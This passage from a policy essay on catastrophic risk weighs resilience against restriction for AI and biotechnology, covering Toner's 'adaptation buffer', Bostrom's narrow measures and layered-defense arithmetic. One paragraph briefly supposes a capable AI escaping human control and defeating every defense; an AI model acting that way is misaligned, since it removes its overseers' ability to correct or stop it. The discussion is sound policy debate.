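American policy gives some weight to both prevention and defense. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organizes a national biodefense program around prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Gronvall similarly wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals alongside DNA screening. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, can deter governments and many terrorists, but not the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

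### Resilience or restriction for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for prioritizing resilience over restricting who can have powerful AI. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so they would put much of the defense in email filters and web browsers. They think keeping AI out of many hands would require drastic enforcement and leave everyone exposed to the failures of the few companies they depended on. This is a version of the worry that a world government would be a single point of failure.

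Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a related argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Because the cost of matching a capability keeps falling, a government trying to keep it from the public has to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing, and eventually ordinary computers. Toner would instead use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading company first achieves a capability and when almost anyone can have it. During those months or years, the government and companies can patch software, improve DNA screening or stock vaccines. At Ho's rate, for example, costs fall a hundredfold in about two and a half years.

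Toner's argument is strong for dangers that society can prepare for in the time available. A company could use most of a two-year buffer to fix flaws that a new AI can find in its software. But two years may be too short to fit filters in most of the world's buildings. In that case, a threshold on training runs could be useful even though it erodes, because it would lengthen the buffer.

Scher and colleagues would object that they worry mainly about losing control of AI, not about misuse. If the first sufficiently capable AI could escape human control and defeat every defense, they argue, restricting AI early would be the only protection. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because they expect AI to change society slowly, and expect people to keep control with ordinary means such as audits and limits on what systems can access. The dispute over restriction is therefore largely about how suddenly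 AI could become dangerous and whether several imperfect safeguards could contain it. Buterin leaves room for both views. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that if other measures weren't enough, large AI chips could carry a lock requiring weekly signatures from three international bodies. One missing signature would stop every locked chip at once, so the signers couldn't secretly exempt anyone they favored.

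### Mapping dangers and reducing the number of attackers

Ćirković proposes acting even earlier, by mapping dangerous technologies before anyone invents them and reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction. He sees both as additions to Bostrom's proposals and thinks governments could begin now. The map would work like the "technology tree" in a strategy game, which shows what a player must discover before each invention. Forecasters could build it from patents, expert surveys and simulations, using methods that allow for uncertainty to combine conflicting judgments.

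Ćirković answers the objection that the task is too complex by arguing that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for instance, thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. These mistakes are a reason not to give up, but they also show how badly experts forecast science. A rough map of a few worrying areas might still help officials decide what to protect first, and it would reveal less than a detailed one.

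He suggests that victims of totalitarianism may keep a moral core that makes them easier to deradicalize, but he has no data on this. Opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing its victims would be worth doing mainly because less repression is good for other reasons, so little would be lost if the effect on catastrophic risk turned out to be small.

### What partial measures leave uncovered

Bostrom supports many narrow measures, including reducing research on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and says that even a little extra time can be valuable. But he argues that these measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. Secrecy and limits on materials would both have failed if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Protective technology fails if it is much harder to develop than the weapon, and an adequate defense against nuclear explosions may be impossible.

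These control points support his view that such protection may be temporary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that the technical barriers to making harmful biological agents are falling faster than governance can adapt. Benchtop machines let users make DNA without ordering it from companies that screen orders, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train AI.

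Several leaky layers can still add up to good protection if there are few attackers. Suppose DNA screening stops 70 percent of attempted pathogen attacks, ordinary police work stops half of the rest, and filters and vaccines contain nine out of ten of the outbreaks that follow. Then 1.5 percent of attempts become catastrophes:

| Attempts | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
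| 3 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 80 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 8,000 | 120 | Practically certain |

With 8,000 attempts, the layers of defence fail completely. They may also fail together, because someone skilled enough to get past screening may also be able to design a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop.

The case for narrower measures is strongest for dangers that people already understand, that require something scarce, and that few people would try to cause. Nuclear terrorism fits this well. Engineered pathogens fit it partly, because many people can get biological tools, though air filters and vaccines can reduce the harm. Misuse of AI fits it while controls or high costs give defenders time to prepare.

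Bostrom's case is strongest for a discovery that needs only common materials, does its damage before anyone can respond, and attracts many users. Nobody has found a technology like that. A pathogen that could kill billions from one release would also be very hard to handle, even with few attackers, unless defences were already in place.

Outsiders can test control points, a practical advantage that control points have over a guardian built for unknown dangers. If disguised DNA orders start getting through again, or small computing clusters start producing AI as good as last year's best, officials will know that a protection is weakening and may have time to strengthen it. Those tests would give no warning of a sudden discovery that bypassed the control points.
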